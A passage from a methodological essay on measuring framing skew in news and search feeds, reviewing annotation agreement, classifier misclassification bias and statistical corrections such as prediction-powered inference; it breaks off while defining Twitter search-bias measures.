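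Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, tested this on articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 US newspapers, mostly from 1990 to 2012. Nineteen undergraduates marked every passage that suggested a category and chose a primary frame for each article. In the first stage, most articles had one annotator, and the annotators got little feedback. Later, nearly every article had two, and the annotators met weekly to discuss the categories they kept confusing. In the last stage, which used immigration articles again, pairs who had chosen different primary frames also met to discuss them.

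Agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles was significantly higher in the last stage than in the first, although only one annotator had worked on both. Same-sex marriage was the hardest issue. For the marked passages, agreement on a version of Krippendorff's alpha was .08 for same-sex marriage, .23 for smoking, and .16 and then .20 for immigration. These figures are low partly because the measure squares the length of every mismatch. If two annotators both noticed a reference to cultural identity but started the passage 50 characters apart, the penalty was 2,500.

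The variation in how many frames people found is more worrying for an auditor. Annotators' averages ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 frames per article. Some of that gap may come from differences in the articles they received, but if the annotator with the lowest average labeled one feed and the annotator with the highest labeled another, most frames would seem far more common in the second feed.

Card and colleagues print one article, a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial on immigration, with both annotators' labels. The annotators agreed exactly on which passages were economic, but they disagreed about the opening paragraph, which grants that critics of illegal immigration have good arguments for stricter policies. One labelled it policy prescription and the other public opinion, and it is hard to call either label wrong.

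### Frames or topics

Ali and Hassan (2022), in *A Survey of Computational Framing Analysis Approaches*, object that the 15 categories are topics. An "economic" label records that an article discusses money, but not how. They give the example of two headlines about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a test of a university's commitment to free speech and the other as a safety concern. They think the codebook would probably put both under law and crime, but in an experiment, people who read the free-speech story were more tolerant of the rally.

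The example doesn't work very well, because the codebook's constitutional freedoms category suits the first headline and its security and safety categories suit the second. Boydstun and colleagues give a better example when they illustrate the morality category for same-sex marriage with both "There is nothing immoral about gay marriage" and "The Bible says marriage is between a man and a woman". The nested frames and the tone code would separate these statements, but a classifier trained only on the 15 categories would not. An audit using that classifier could find that a feed had doubled its share of morality stories, but not which side had gained.

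In *Media Framing*, a review of 152 papers, Otmakhova, Khanehzar and Frermann (2024) agree that most computational work on emphasis frames treats them as topics. They add their own criterion, that a text frames something only if a competing interpretation was available. One of their invented sentences states that Luis Garavito, a convicted serial killer, ruthlessly killed over 190 people. It has a villain, victims and a loaded adverb, but they don't count it as a frame because nobody could seriously cast him in another role. They do count a sentence that blames Donald Trump's COVID-19 policies for thousands of deaths, because people can dispute who was responsible. The two sentences are worded almost alike, so to tell them apart, a classifier needs information that isn't in the text about what else a writer could have said. A current language model probably has that background knowledge,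 but it would need instructions to use it.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Frames in News Headlines and Its Application to Analyzing News Framing*, had already tried to avoid this problem by covering a single issue. Their Gun Violence Frame Corpus is a set of US headlines with a codebook for the gun violence debate. Four of the codebook's nine frames are generic (politics, public opinion, society and culture, and economic consequences). The other five are gun rights, gun control, mental health, safety in schools and public places, and race and ethnicity.

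Two graduate students failed to reach the required agreement on their first 100 headlines. After a second training session they reached an alpha of .90 for the main frame, and one of them then labelled the other 2,790 headlines alone. The .90 is probably too high. The students reported 96.04% agreement on a second frame, which fits 97 headlines out of 101 but no smaller sample. They must therefore have counted the whole batch, including headlines that had nothing to do with US gun violence and so had no frame to disagree about. In the finished corpus, 57% of headlines were irrelevant. If the batch was similar, the students disagreed about the main frame on about six of some 44 relevant headlines, which means they agreed on 86% of them instead of the reported 94%.

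Liu and colleagues then trained BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to a task with labelled examples. It matched the main frame on 84% of the relevant headlines. With headlines from the Media Frames Corpus, the same method's accuracy was between 52% and 72%, depending on the issue. Part of the difference is due to the corpus having more categories, since accuracy rose to between 67% and 83% when Liu and colleagues kept only its five most common ones.

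A narrower codebook seems to have helped, but some of the gain came from rules that have little to do with framing. BERT did very well on politics (90%), and Ali and Hassan point out that the codebook assigned a headline to politics if it mentioned a politician's name. People and programs can both follow such a rule almost perfectly, but it doesn't identify frames in Entman's sense.

Liu and colleagues also preferred some of BERT's answers to the human labels, even though those answers count as errors in the 84% figure. The human label for a headline about a man charged in a "stand your ground" shooting was mental health, apparently because the headline mentioned threats. BERT chose race and ethnicity, which the researchers thought fitted better because there is evidence of racial bias in how courts apply such laws.

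### One coder's labels: the Swiss pension votes

*Finding frames with BERT* (Jumle, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to detect Semetko and Valkenburg's five frames for an audit of Google and Bing. The researchers first asked a representative sample of the Swiss population what they would search for before two votes in March 2024, one on an extra yearly pension payment and one on raising the retirement age. Automated agents entered those queries and saved the top ten results. The researchers machine-translated the pages into English and split them into paragraphs. One research assistant labelled 2,736 paragraphs for training and another 119 for testing.

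The codebook reduced Semetko and Valkenburg's 20 questions to one or two per frame and included a "no frame" option. The assistant could record several frames but had to mark the most pronounced one, and the model was trained to predict only that frame. The F1 scores below come from cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into five parts and label each part with a model trained on the other four.

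| Main frame | Paragraphs | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 953 | 35% | .99 |
| Human interest | 780 | 29% | .99 |
| Attribution of responsibility | 541 | 20% | .98 |
| Economic | 365 | 13% | .99 |
| Conflict | 83 | 3% | .90 |
| Morality | 14 | 0.5% | .00 |

The assistant's labels are also a small audit result. Human interest was more than twice as common as the economic frame in what the two engines returned about pensions. But Jumle and colleagues don't separate Google from Bing, and they have no baseline. The figure is also hard to compare with the 3% to 6.5% that Poudel and Weninger found in headlines, because the Swiss codebook counts a paragraph as human interest if it emphasises how a problem affects people, and much writing about pensions does that.

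The model labelled none of the 14 morality paragraphs correctly. It labelled six as conflict, three as human interest, two as responsibility and three as unframed. These errors hardly matter for pensions, but they would for abortion. If a fifth of the paragraphs in a set of abortion results had a morality frame and the model mislabelled them in the same proportions, it would report no morality frames and inflate the conflict share by almost nine percentage points.

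The model's macro-F1 of .92 on the 119 test paragraphs does not reflect this failure. If one of the six categories had scored zero, the average could be at most five sixths, or .83, so the .92 can't include a zero for morality. The test set most likely contained no morality paragraphs, since at the rate in the training data, 119 paragraphs would include only 0.6 of them on average.

Before the main labelling, the assistant and one of the researchers who helped write the codebook each labelled the same 35 paragraphs, with a kappa of .74. At the frame rates in the table, that means they agreed on about 28 of the 35, or 80%. With so few paragraphs, the true kappa could plausibly lie between about .57 and .91. (The paper prints .74 as the upper limit, presumably by mistake.) In cross-validation, the model agreed with the assistant on 98% of paragraphs, a much higher rate than the researcher's.

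Repeated text may explain part of this, since pages about the same vote often quote the same official wording, and a model can easily label a paragraph it has already seen in training. But the main reason is probably that the model learned from the assistant's labels. For example, a paragraph about a widow who can't heat her flat on her pension contains both a human example and a cost. Suppose the assistant always labels such paragraphs as human interest, while the colleague, who has only the written codebook, always labels them as economic. After a few dozen examples, the model will choose human interest too. Because the assistant also labelled the test, the model's answers on these paragraphs will all be scored as correct and the colleague's as wrong.

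The model's score therefore doesn't show how well it would agree with other readers. If it matches the assistant on 98% of paragraphs and the assistant matches the colleague on 80%, the model can match the colleague on at most 82%. Whether its labels capture the intended concept depends on the assistant's judgement. A better test would use labels from two people who had no part in creating the training data.

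Jumle and colleagues warn that they tested only one topic, that translation may have lost some meaning, and that anyone using the model on other issues should check it first.

### Mpox coverage, task by task

Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, compared people, older models and generative models on the same 3,314 articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic, drawn from 131 news outlets. Two of the researchers did the coding. The tasks were to decide whether an article was really about mpox, list the frames, and detect those frames in each article.

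Naïve Bayes, the simplest model, learns which words go with which label and ignores their order. Like BERT and its variant DeBERTa, it was trained on the coders' labels. The generative models were Llama 3.1 (a small version that runs on a laptop), OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The kappas in the table measure how well the coders agreed with each other and how well each model agreed with the first author's final labels.

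| | Relevance | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Coders, first round | .82 | .57 |
| Coders, second round | .97 | .84 |
| Naïve Bayes | .90 | .28 |
| BERT | .91 | .41 |
| DeBERTa | .95 | .45 |
| Llama 3.1, instructions only | .81 | .46 |
| Llama 3.1, trained | .89 | .48 |
| GPT-OSS, instructions only | .80 | .52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | .88 | .63 |

Counting words is nearly enough to judge relevance, since an article that mentions monkeypox five times is probably about it. All three older models judged relevance better than Claude. Word counts failed to identify frames, and the generative models did best on that task.

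The coders came up with seven frames and Llama with eleven, and Llama's list matched five of the coders' frames. The resemblance was partly superficial. The coders' "global relations" frame covered arguments for putting one's own country first and for cooperation, while Llama's "global health cooperation" covered obstacles to getting health care around the world. When Kunjar and colleagues had the same model label articles with each codebook, it gave different labels even for frames that sounded alike.

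Kunjar and colleagues conclude that people outperformed every model. That holds for the second round, but the coders had discussed their disagreements before it, and the models hadn't. In the first round the coders agreed at .57, a little below Claude's .63. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Claude was scored against labels already cleaned up through the discussion. Still, Claude seems to have done about as well as a competent coder who had read the codebook but not yet discussed it. The researchers also gave models human feedback, but it didn't reproduce the effect of the discussion.

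Averages hide large differences between frames. Claude scored .95 on racial disparities and .88 on human-interest stories, but only .42 on epidemic preparedness. The coders' initial scores were also low on preparedness (.48), global relations (.39) and broader health issues (.46), and Claude scored no higher than .51 on any of these three. A frame's difficulty seems to depend largely on how clearly the codebook defines it and how openly articles express it.

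The highest scores depend on very few articles. Only 12 of the 100 test articles contained the racial disparities frame, so a kappa of .95 corresponds to one error, and the coders' final kappa of .90 corresponds to two disagreements.

DeBERTa beat Claude on the two most common frames, sexual stigma (.61 against .47) and preparedness (.52 against .42). Kunjar and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of training examples for those frames. But the first author labelled all 400 training articles and also supplied the gold standard. DeBERTa may have learned how that person applied the two frames, as the Swiss classifier did with its assistant, while Claude had only the written definitions. If so, DeBERTa's lead would shrink if both models were scored against the second coder's labels, which the researchers could easily check.

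The openly available generative models also wrongly detected frames much more often than they missed them, so an auditor who used one would overstate how common most frames are.

### A model that agreed better than the coders

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) found the opposite gap between people and models in a study of headlines about Bangladesh's 2026 measles outbreak. The study collected 403 headlines from seven English-language outlets. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each headline's stance as amplifying the risk, assigning blame, reassuring, or neutrally informing. These stances work much like issue-specific frames. The model received instructions from the codebook and five worked examples.

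Two people labelled 153 of the headlines and agreed at a kappa of .48. A third analyst settled their 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's rules. The model's labels, compared with the resulting gold standard, had a kappa of .89 and an accuracy of 93%, or about 11 errors. Even if all 11 were on disputed headlines, the model chose the same label as the third analyst on 56 of the 67, or 84%.

The .89 is impressive and suggests the model applied the rules more consistently than the two coders did. Under one rule, any count of cases or deaths amplifies the risk, even without alarming words. Under another, mentioning a vaccine shortage isn't blame unless the headline says someone or something is at fault. The third analyst used these rules to settle disputes and the model had them in its instructions, so the .89 mostly measures whether the analyst and the model reach the same answer when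 given the same rules. Ahmed notes that the first two coders worked without seeing the model's labels, but doesn't say whether the third analyst had seen them. If so, the .89 would be much weaker evidence of agreement.

The rules also shaped the findings. The share of headlines classed as amplifying risk rose from 44% in March to 84% in June. Newspapers had more deaths to report as the epidemic went on, and the first rule counted every headline with a death toll as amplifying risk. Someone else could reasonably have classed a bare death toll as neutral, and the rise might then have been much smaller. Likewise, Ahmed's finding that only about 9% of headlines assigned blame depends on a strict definition of blame. A kappa of .89 doesn't show which definition is better, since a model could apply either one accurately.

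The coders' agreement on sentiment was only .37 when they could choose negative, neutral or positive, because they drew the line between neutral and positive differently. Ahmed merged those two categories, and agreement rose to .78.

### Noise or a property of frames

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise that better instructions and training can remove, and several of these studies support that view. The students in the gun violence study agreed much more after a second training session, as did the mpox coders after a discussion. Nakamura and colleagues got a similar improvement by rewriting instructions.

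*Retain or Reframe?* (2025) applies the same idea to the categories themselves. Its authors looked for labels that annotators of the Media Frames Corpus had confused on every issue, and merged them: legality with crime, and politics with policy. They ended up with nine categories plus "other", and had people label single sentences instead of whole articles. Alpha then ranged from .63 for morality to .89 for economic. They also trained a classifier on sentences derived mostly from the old corpus. Its F1 was .66 on held-out sentences of the same kind, but .77 on newly labelled sentences from articles and .83 on reader comments. A model would normally do worse on new material, so errors in the old labels had probably been lowering its score. (The new test was somewhat easier, though, since the researchers discarded 13 sentences that they couldn't settle.)

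Once the labels are merged, a sentence about whether a law is constitutional gets the same label as one about a burglary, so an audit can no longer distinguish them. Agreement rose partly because the annotators no longer had to make some of the hardest choices.

Card and colleagues, by contrast, attribute much of the disagreement to valid differences in interpretation and want to preserve it in the data, though they accept that some comes from mistakes. Even after pairs of their trained annotators discussed an article, some still chose different primary frames. This would be expected if a frame depends partly on the reader. One person might read an article about the cost of housing refugees as a story about public money, and another might read it as a story about duty, without either misreading it. On this view, a discussion that raises kappa may only have given two coders a shared convention.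 One could test this by giving the final codebook to two people who missed the discussion and measuring how well they agree.

Some of the disagreement is probably annotator error, and some is probably legitimate variation in how people read a text. Training helped in nearly every study, which it couldn't have done if all the variation had been legitimate. But the annotators in *Retain or Reframe?* agreed much more on economic sentences than on moral ones, and carelessness doesn't easily explain that difference. Texts usually mention money explicitly, while a moral appeal often depends on the reader's own values.

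A frame label can therefore be right or wrong relative to a codebook, provided that the rules are explicit enough. Ahmed's rules determine whether a death toll counts as amplifying the risk, which the headline alone doesn't settle. Statistical correction for classifier errors doesn't remove this dependence on the codebook, because it moves the estimates towards the gold standard, whatever convention that standard follows.

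An auditor can still measure a skew when stories have no single correct label. Suppose one coder finds the conflict frame in 30% of the stories in a feed and 20% of the stories available to it (the baseline), while a second, who applies the category more broadly, finds it in 45% and 34%. They disagree about many individual stories, but both find that the feed favours conflict by 10 or 11 percentage points. If the second coder had instead found 45% in both, the skew would depend on whose definition of conflict the auditor adopted. To check whether a skew holds under both definitions, the auditor needs two sets of labels for both the feed and the baseline. With a language model this takes little time or money, since the auditor can write two defensible definitions of a frame and have the model apply each to every story.

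## How classifier errors create or hide a skew: the Perspective toxicity score

Labelling a feed and its baseline with the same model gives a fair comparison only if the model makes the same mistakes on both. If it misses more conflict stories in one than the other, part of the reported skew comes from the classifier. This is called misclassification bias, and *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that it can appear even when the classifier is quite accurate.

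TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring program from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Alphabet. They used 448,000 reader comments from English-language news sites, taken from a collection Jigsaw had released. Several people had judged whether each comment was toxic and whether it disclosed an aspect of personal identity, such as race or ethnicity, and the researchers treated the majority view as the truth. Perspective matched it on 92% of the comments, with an F1 of .79, and many auditors would have checked no further. But the program disproportionately flagged harmless comments as toxic if they disclosed race or ethnicity, even though the correlation between its errors and disclosure was only .12.

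The researchers then ran two regressions, each once with the human toxicity labels and once with Perspective's. The first tested what predicts toxicity. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but with the human labels there was no detectable relationship, so the classifier had produced a false finding. The second tested what predicts identity disclosure. With the human labels, disclosure was directly related to likes, but using Perspective's labels hid this relationship.

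The false finding was tiny, and it reached statistical significance partly because the dataset was so large. Among 448,000 comments, a correlation of .003 is enough for significance, and the correlation between likes and Perspective's errors was about .007. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by reading a few hundred comments.

Researchers rarely correct for such errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers, some of them to measure frames. Of the 48 studies, 85% reported accuracy figures such as precision or recall, 19% acknowledged that misclassified texts might distort the measurements, and one corrected for the distortion. Ninety percent reported proportions or similar simple statistics, which most audits rely on.

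### Error rates and shares

Two error rates link the share a classifier reports to the true share. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the fraction of stories with a frame that the classifier finds. Specificity is the fraction of stories without the frame that it correctly leaves unlabelled. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the frames found and the second counts the false alarms. A classifier that finds 40 of 50 conflict stories and raises 20 false alarms among 150 others has a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .867. It turns a true share of 25% into .25 × .80 + .75 × .133, or 30%. Solving for the true share gives

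true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which here is (.30 + .867 − 1) / (.80 + .867 − 1) = .25.

The table applies the first formula to three invented pairs of feeds. Feed B could equally be the baseline.

| Pair | Feed | True conflict share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | A | 20% | .90 | .95 | 22% |
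| | B | 20% | .70 | .95 | 18% |
| Shrunken gap | A | 30% | .80 | .90 | 31% |
| | B | 20% | .80 | .90 | 24% |
| Reversed gap | A | 24% | .70 | .95 | 20.6% |
| | B | 20% | .90 | .95 | 22% |

In the false-gap pair, the audit shows a four-point difference between identical feeds. Collecting more stories would make the auditor more confident in this false result. With 5,000 stories from each feed, the gap would be five times its standard error.

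When the error rates are the same in both feeds, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the shrunken-gap pair this factor is .7, so ten points become seven. This case may be why many researchers believe that errors can hide differences but not create them, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues call a widespread misconception. In the reversed-gap pair, feed A has more conflict but appears to have less.

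A classifier can have different error rates on two feeds because the feeds contain different items. Suppose a toxicity classifier correctly flags 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, or 15% if they mention the writer's race. Two feeds each contain 10% toxic comments. If a tenth of the harmless comments in the first feed and four tenths in the second mention the writer's race, the classifier will report 13.4% toxicity in the first and 16.1% in the second. An audit would conclude that the second feed promotes toxic comments, although the feeds differ only in how many harmless comments mention race.

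Using a classifier on a different genre of text can also create or hide a skew. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite work showing that Perspective, which Jigsaw developed for social media comments, performs much worse on news text. Its scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing news stories with social media posts.

Inverting the formula is an old idea, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine among earlier corrections of this kind. But the inversion works only with the right error rates for each feed. An auditor who checked the classifier on a mixture of the two feeds in the false-gap pair would measure a sensitivity of about .80. Using that figure for both feeds gives "corrected" shares of 22.7% and 17.3%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 5.3.

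The error rates are also estimates. A random sample of 200 stories with a 25% conflict share contains about 50 conflict stories, and a sensitivity of .80 measured on 50 stories has a margin of error of 11 points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for poor classifiers, so it magnifies every error. The Swiss pension classifier found none of the 14 morality paragraphs in its training data, and no formula can recover the share of a frame that a classifier never finds.

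### Three ways to correct the labels

Newer corrections also need human labels for a sample of the items, but they can produce a proper margin of error and account for classifier errors that differ between feeds.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the simplest one. For a share, it is

estimate = classifier's share among all the stories + (human share − classifier's share) in a random labelled sample.

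Suppose a classifier finds conflict in 31% of 10,000 stories. People label another 200 stories, drawn at random from the same feed, and find conflict in 25% of them, while the classifier finds it in 30%. The classifier is five points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the feed is 31 − 5 = 26%. This method works however biased the classifier is, and it doesn't require knowing the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. It does assume that the labelled stories are a random sample of the same material and that the classifier wasn't trained on them.

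The margin of error depends mostly on how often the person and the classifier disagree. If the classifier makes the errors described above (20 false alarms and 10 misses in 200, or 85% accuracy), the 95% margin is 5.4 points. With the 200 human labels alone, it would be 6.0 points. So the 10,000 machine labels add only about as much precision as 47 more human labels would.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a refinement that makes better use of weak classifiers. The classifier's labels are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 0 leaves out the classifier's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Here the best weight is about .6, which cuts the margin to 4.7 points, as if people had labelled about 330 stories. A more accurate classifier would help far more, since with one that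 was right 97% of the time, the same 200 human labels would give as precise an estimate as about 1,100 would alone.

In the false-gap pair, correcting each feed with its own human-labeled sample would on average lower feed A's share by two points and raise feed B's by two, giving 20% for both. A single sample drawn half from each feed would leave the false gap in place, because the two errors would cancel and the correction would be zero. With 200 labels per feed, even the weighted version would have a margin of error of about 5.2 points on the gap between the feeds, which is more than the four-point gap itself. Reducing that margin to four points would take about 350 human labels from each feed.

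Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for cases where the auditor wants to sample unevenly or run a regression, for instance to compare feeds while holding topic constant. It works like this:

1. Choose the stories for people to label at random, with a probability known for every story. The probability may differ between stories but can't be zero for any of them.
2. Split all the stories into groups. For each group, train a model on the human-labelled stories in the other groups to predict the human label from the classifier's label and anything else that helps, such as the outlet.
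3. Start with that prediction as each story's new label. If a person labelled the story, add the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the story's probability of selection.
4. Run the analysis on the new labels.

Suppose a story has a prediction of .7 and a one-in-ten chance of being selected for human labeling. If it isn't selected, its new label is .7. If it is selected and people find the frame (a human label of 1), its new label is .7 + .3/.1 = 3.7. Over repeated draws the new label averages .9 × .7 + .1 × 3.7 = 1, which is correct, even though 3.7 makes no sense as a label for a single story. If the story doesn't have the frame, the average is 0. This works however bad the prediction is, because the auditor sets the chance of selection.

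The requirement that every story could receive a human label is easy to break by accident. When Poudel and Weninger checked GPT-4, they left out the headlines their coders disagreed on, so their check can't be used to correct the frame shares for the search engines.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets. They estimated how common each category was using 100 human labels and labels from flan-ul2, an open language model that is now well out of date. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points for three of the tasks.

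| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels only | 100 human labels only | Both, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For toxicity, the correction removed a very large bias, but discarding the model's labels also removed it. For emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the estimate closest to the truth, probably because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled. An auditor without human labels could not know that the errors had cancelled, and the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

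Maximum likelihood adjustment, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose, instead models the classifier's errors. The researcher specifies two equations. The first gives the probability that a story has the frame, depending on the feed and any other variables of interest. The second, the error model, gives the probability of each classifier label, depending on whether the story has the frame and on anything else that might affect the errors. If a person has labelled a story, that label goes into both equations as the true value. If nobody has, the calculation includes both possibilities, that the story has the frame and that it doesn't, and weights each by its probability. A computer then searches for the parameters that make all the observed labels most likely. With no other variables, this reduces to the share formula above.

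Maximum likelihood adjustment depends on a correct error model. If Perspective's errors vary with identity disclosure and the researcher leaves disclosure out of the model, the bias can remain. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning avoid that risk because they rely on random sampling instead of an error model. But maximum likelihood adjustment can handle a classifier that measures an explanatory variable, as in the Perspective regression on identity disclosure, while design-based supervised learning, as published by Egami and colleagues, covers only outcomes.

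TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their correction for classifier errors with three older ones in simulations where the classifiers were right only 72% to 74% of the time. Only theirs recovered the true relationships in all four scenarios. In the hardest scenario, though, it did much better than human labels alone only when the dataset was large. It also worked on the Perspective examples, but with a random sample of 10,000 human labels, which is more than most audits have.

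An auditor can apply any of these corrections to an old audit without running the classifier again, if the classifier's labels still exist. This matters for Perspective because it will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates ready-made software packages for prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning.

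### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. People often disagree about frames, but even coders who agree perfectly can create a false skew. Suppose 20% of the stories in each of two countries' feeds are conflict stories. The coders know one country's politics well and recognise 90% of its conflict stories, but they recognise only 70% of the other's. If they never mislabel other stories as conflict, they will report shares of 18% and 14%. Even if a classifier had correctly reported 20% for both feeds, correcting it to match the coders would create a false gap of four percentage points.

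In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) tested how much coders' errors bias estimates. They simulated 50,000 items and two coders with different error rates, making some items hard for everyone. They applied the standard correction, using the coders' majority label as the gold standard. Estimates of a regression slope whose true value was 1 were too low by .41 to .85, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The majority vote didn't help much because the coders tended to make the same mistakes on the hard items.

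Plain shares looked much better, with an average bias below one percentage point, but the intervals were too narrow. They contained the true share 82% of the time in the easiest scenario, 57% in the one meant to be realistic and 43% in the hardest. This is probably because each simulated pair of coders had its own bias, and these biases cancelled out over 1,000 runs. A real audit has only one pair of coders, so their bias does not cancel out.

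The true share in these simulations was also about 43%, and at that level false alarms and misses roughly balance. Coders with a sensitivity and specificity of .90 would report 44%. But for a rare frame with a true share of 5%, the same coders would report 14%.

Chew and Williams propose adding an expert's labels to those of the classifier and the human coders. Two coders label a random sample, and an expert then decides the correct label for a random part of it. The expert should see more of the items on which the coders disagreed, but also some on which they agreed, since coders can agree on a wrong answer. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier. Chew and Williams tested it on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments by estimating how personal attacks vary with whether the writer was logged in. The standard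 correction missed the target slope of −1.42 by about .33, while the new method missed it by less than .01. The test is somewhat artificial because the labels treated as correct came from another panel of crowd workers.

The expert can be wrong too, and then the corrected result has the expert's bias. Chew and Williams say their method can't guarantee that the labels capture the concept the researchers had in mind. Halterman and Keith, in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that language models make this problem easier to overlook. Human coders asked to find "protests" would want to know whether a strike counts, so the researcher would have to decide, whereas a model will label the texts without that decision.

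### How often model labels change a conclusion

Perspective is a single classifier with fixed behaviour. With a general language model, the researcher chooses the model and writes the prompt, and each combination is in effect a different classifier. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions, intended or not, that result from these choices.

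They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including several on frames, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem. A frame audit also compares how often a frame appears in two groups of texts. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if the two results differed on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

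The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure combines three kinds of error:

- where the human labels showed no significant difference, it found one in 26% of cases;
- where they did show one, it missed the difference in 32% of cases;
- in another 4% of those cases, it found a significant difference in the wrong direction.

The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% for randomly assigned labels. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average. For an audit that reports a skew in percentage points, this error in size may be more worrying than how often the models are wrong.

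Frame classification was among the worst tasks, with error rates above 65% for some models. But one of the frame tasks with these rates had only 311 tweets and ten frames, or about 31 per frame. When so few tweets are split into two groups, changing a handful of labels can change whether a difference is significant. The high rate therefore partly reflects the small dataset, and this would be less of a problem in a large audit.

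The models' task was also easier than it would be in an audit because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which included some of the hardest cases. This filtering weakens their finding that human agreement doesn't predict how often the models lead to wrong conclusions, because it left many tasks with perfect agreement and therefore little variation to test.

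Higher accuracy helped, but on one task some labels with an F1 of .93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

A dishonest researcher could easily get a false result by choosing which model and prompt to report. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. These figures depend on how many combinations the researcher tries, and the full set had at least 90 per hypothesis.

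Baumann and colleagues also tested the corrections. Without them, the researchers got false positives for 30% to 38% of the null hypotheses, even when they replaced some model labels with human ones. A method related to prediction-powered inference reduced this to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the share of real differences that the analyses missed, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

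Model labels can still be useful. The corrected results missed more differences because their margins of error reflected the real uncertainty, and 100 human labels are too few to detect a small difference. As the arithmetic above shows, how much the model adds depends on its accuracy. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones should do better on clear-cut tasks. Whether they do much better on frames depends on whether the codebook clearly defines the right label.

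Dallas Card, who led the work on the Media Frames Corpus, calls the results "extremely useful and important" in his reply, *Language Model Hacking*, but also raises questions about them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) suggests that the choice of model still matters. It reports that even frontier models persistently disagree, and describes choosing a model as choosing a particular error profile.

Repeating an analysis with several models or prompts, as is commonly recommended, can reveal that a result is unstable, but if they all err in the same direction, only human labels will show it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends at least two combinations of model and prompt, but its own results include an error that trying every prompt would not have revealed. When a Mistral model labelled the stance of texts about abortion, the share it classed as "against" ranged from 37% with a prompt that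 stressed safety to 54% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the human labels, the share was 67.5%, more than 13 points above the top of that range.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) aims to stop researchers from choosing a model because it gives the result they want. Researchers would commit to an analysis in advance and run it on the next model released, whose labels they can't yet have seen. To test for false findings, the paper uses models to identify AI-written text among scientific peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available. Presumably an AI wrote none of them, so every positive label is a false alarm and the share of positive labels equals 1 − specificity. News auditors could use this test if they have stories that certainly lack a category. It requires no human labelling, but it doesn't measure sensitivity,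 and auditors would need such stories from each feed they want to compare.

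## Political search on Twitter and Google: supply, ranking and user choice

The audits of news search engines and of RT on Facebook both lacked frame shares for the supply, and even perfect labels wouldn't have provided them. Twitter search in 2015 was unusually well suited to measuring supply, because researchers could collect the tweets containing a search term as people posted them. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) used such a collection to separate the slant of the available tweets from the slant that Twitter's ranking added.

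### Input, output and ranking bias

Each tweet gets a leaning *s* between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic). For a query with *n* relevant tweets, of which the search page shows the top *r*,

input bias = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*, over all the relevant tweets;

B(*k*) = the mean leaning of the top *k* results;

output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(*r*)) / *r*;

ranking bias = output bias − input bias.

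The input bias is the average bias a user would see if Twitter picked relevant tweets at random. The output bias averages the running mean of bias at each position on the page, so the first result counts toward every mean and the last result toward only one. Suppose a query has four relevant tweets, and Twitter puts the two Democratic ones first.

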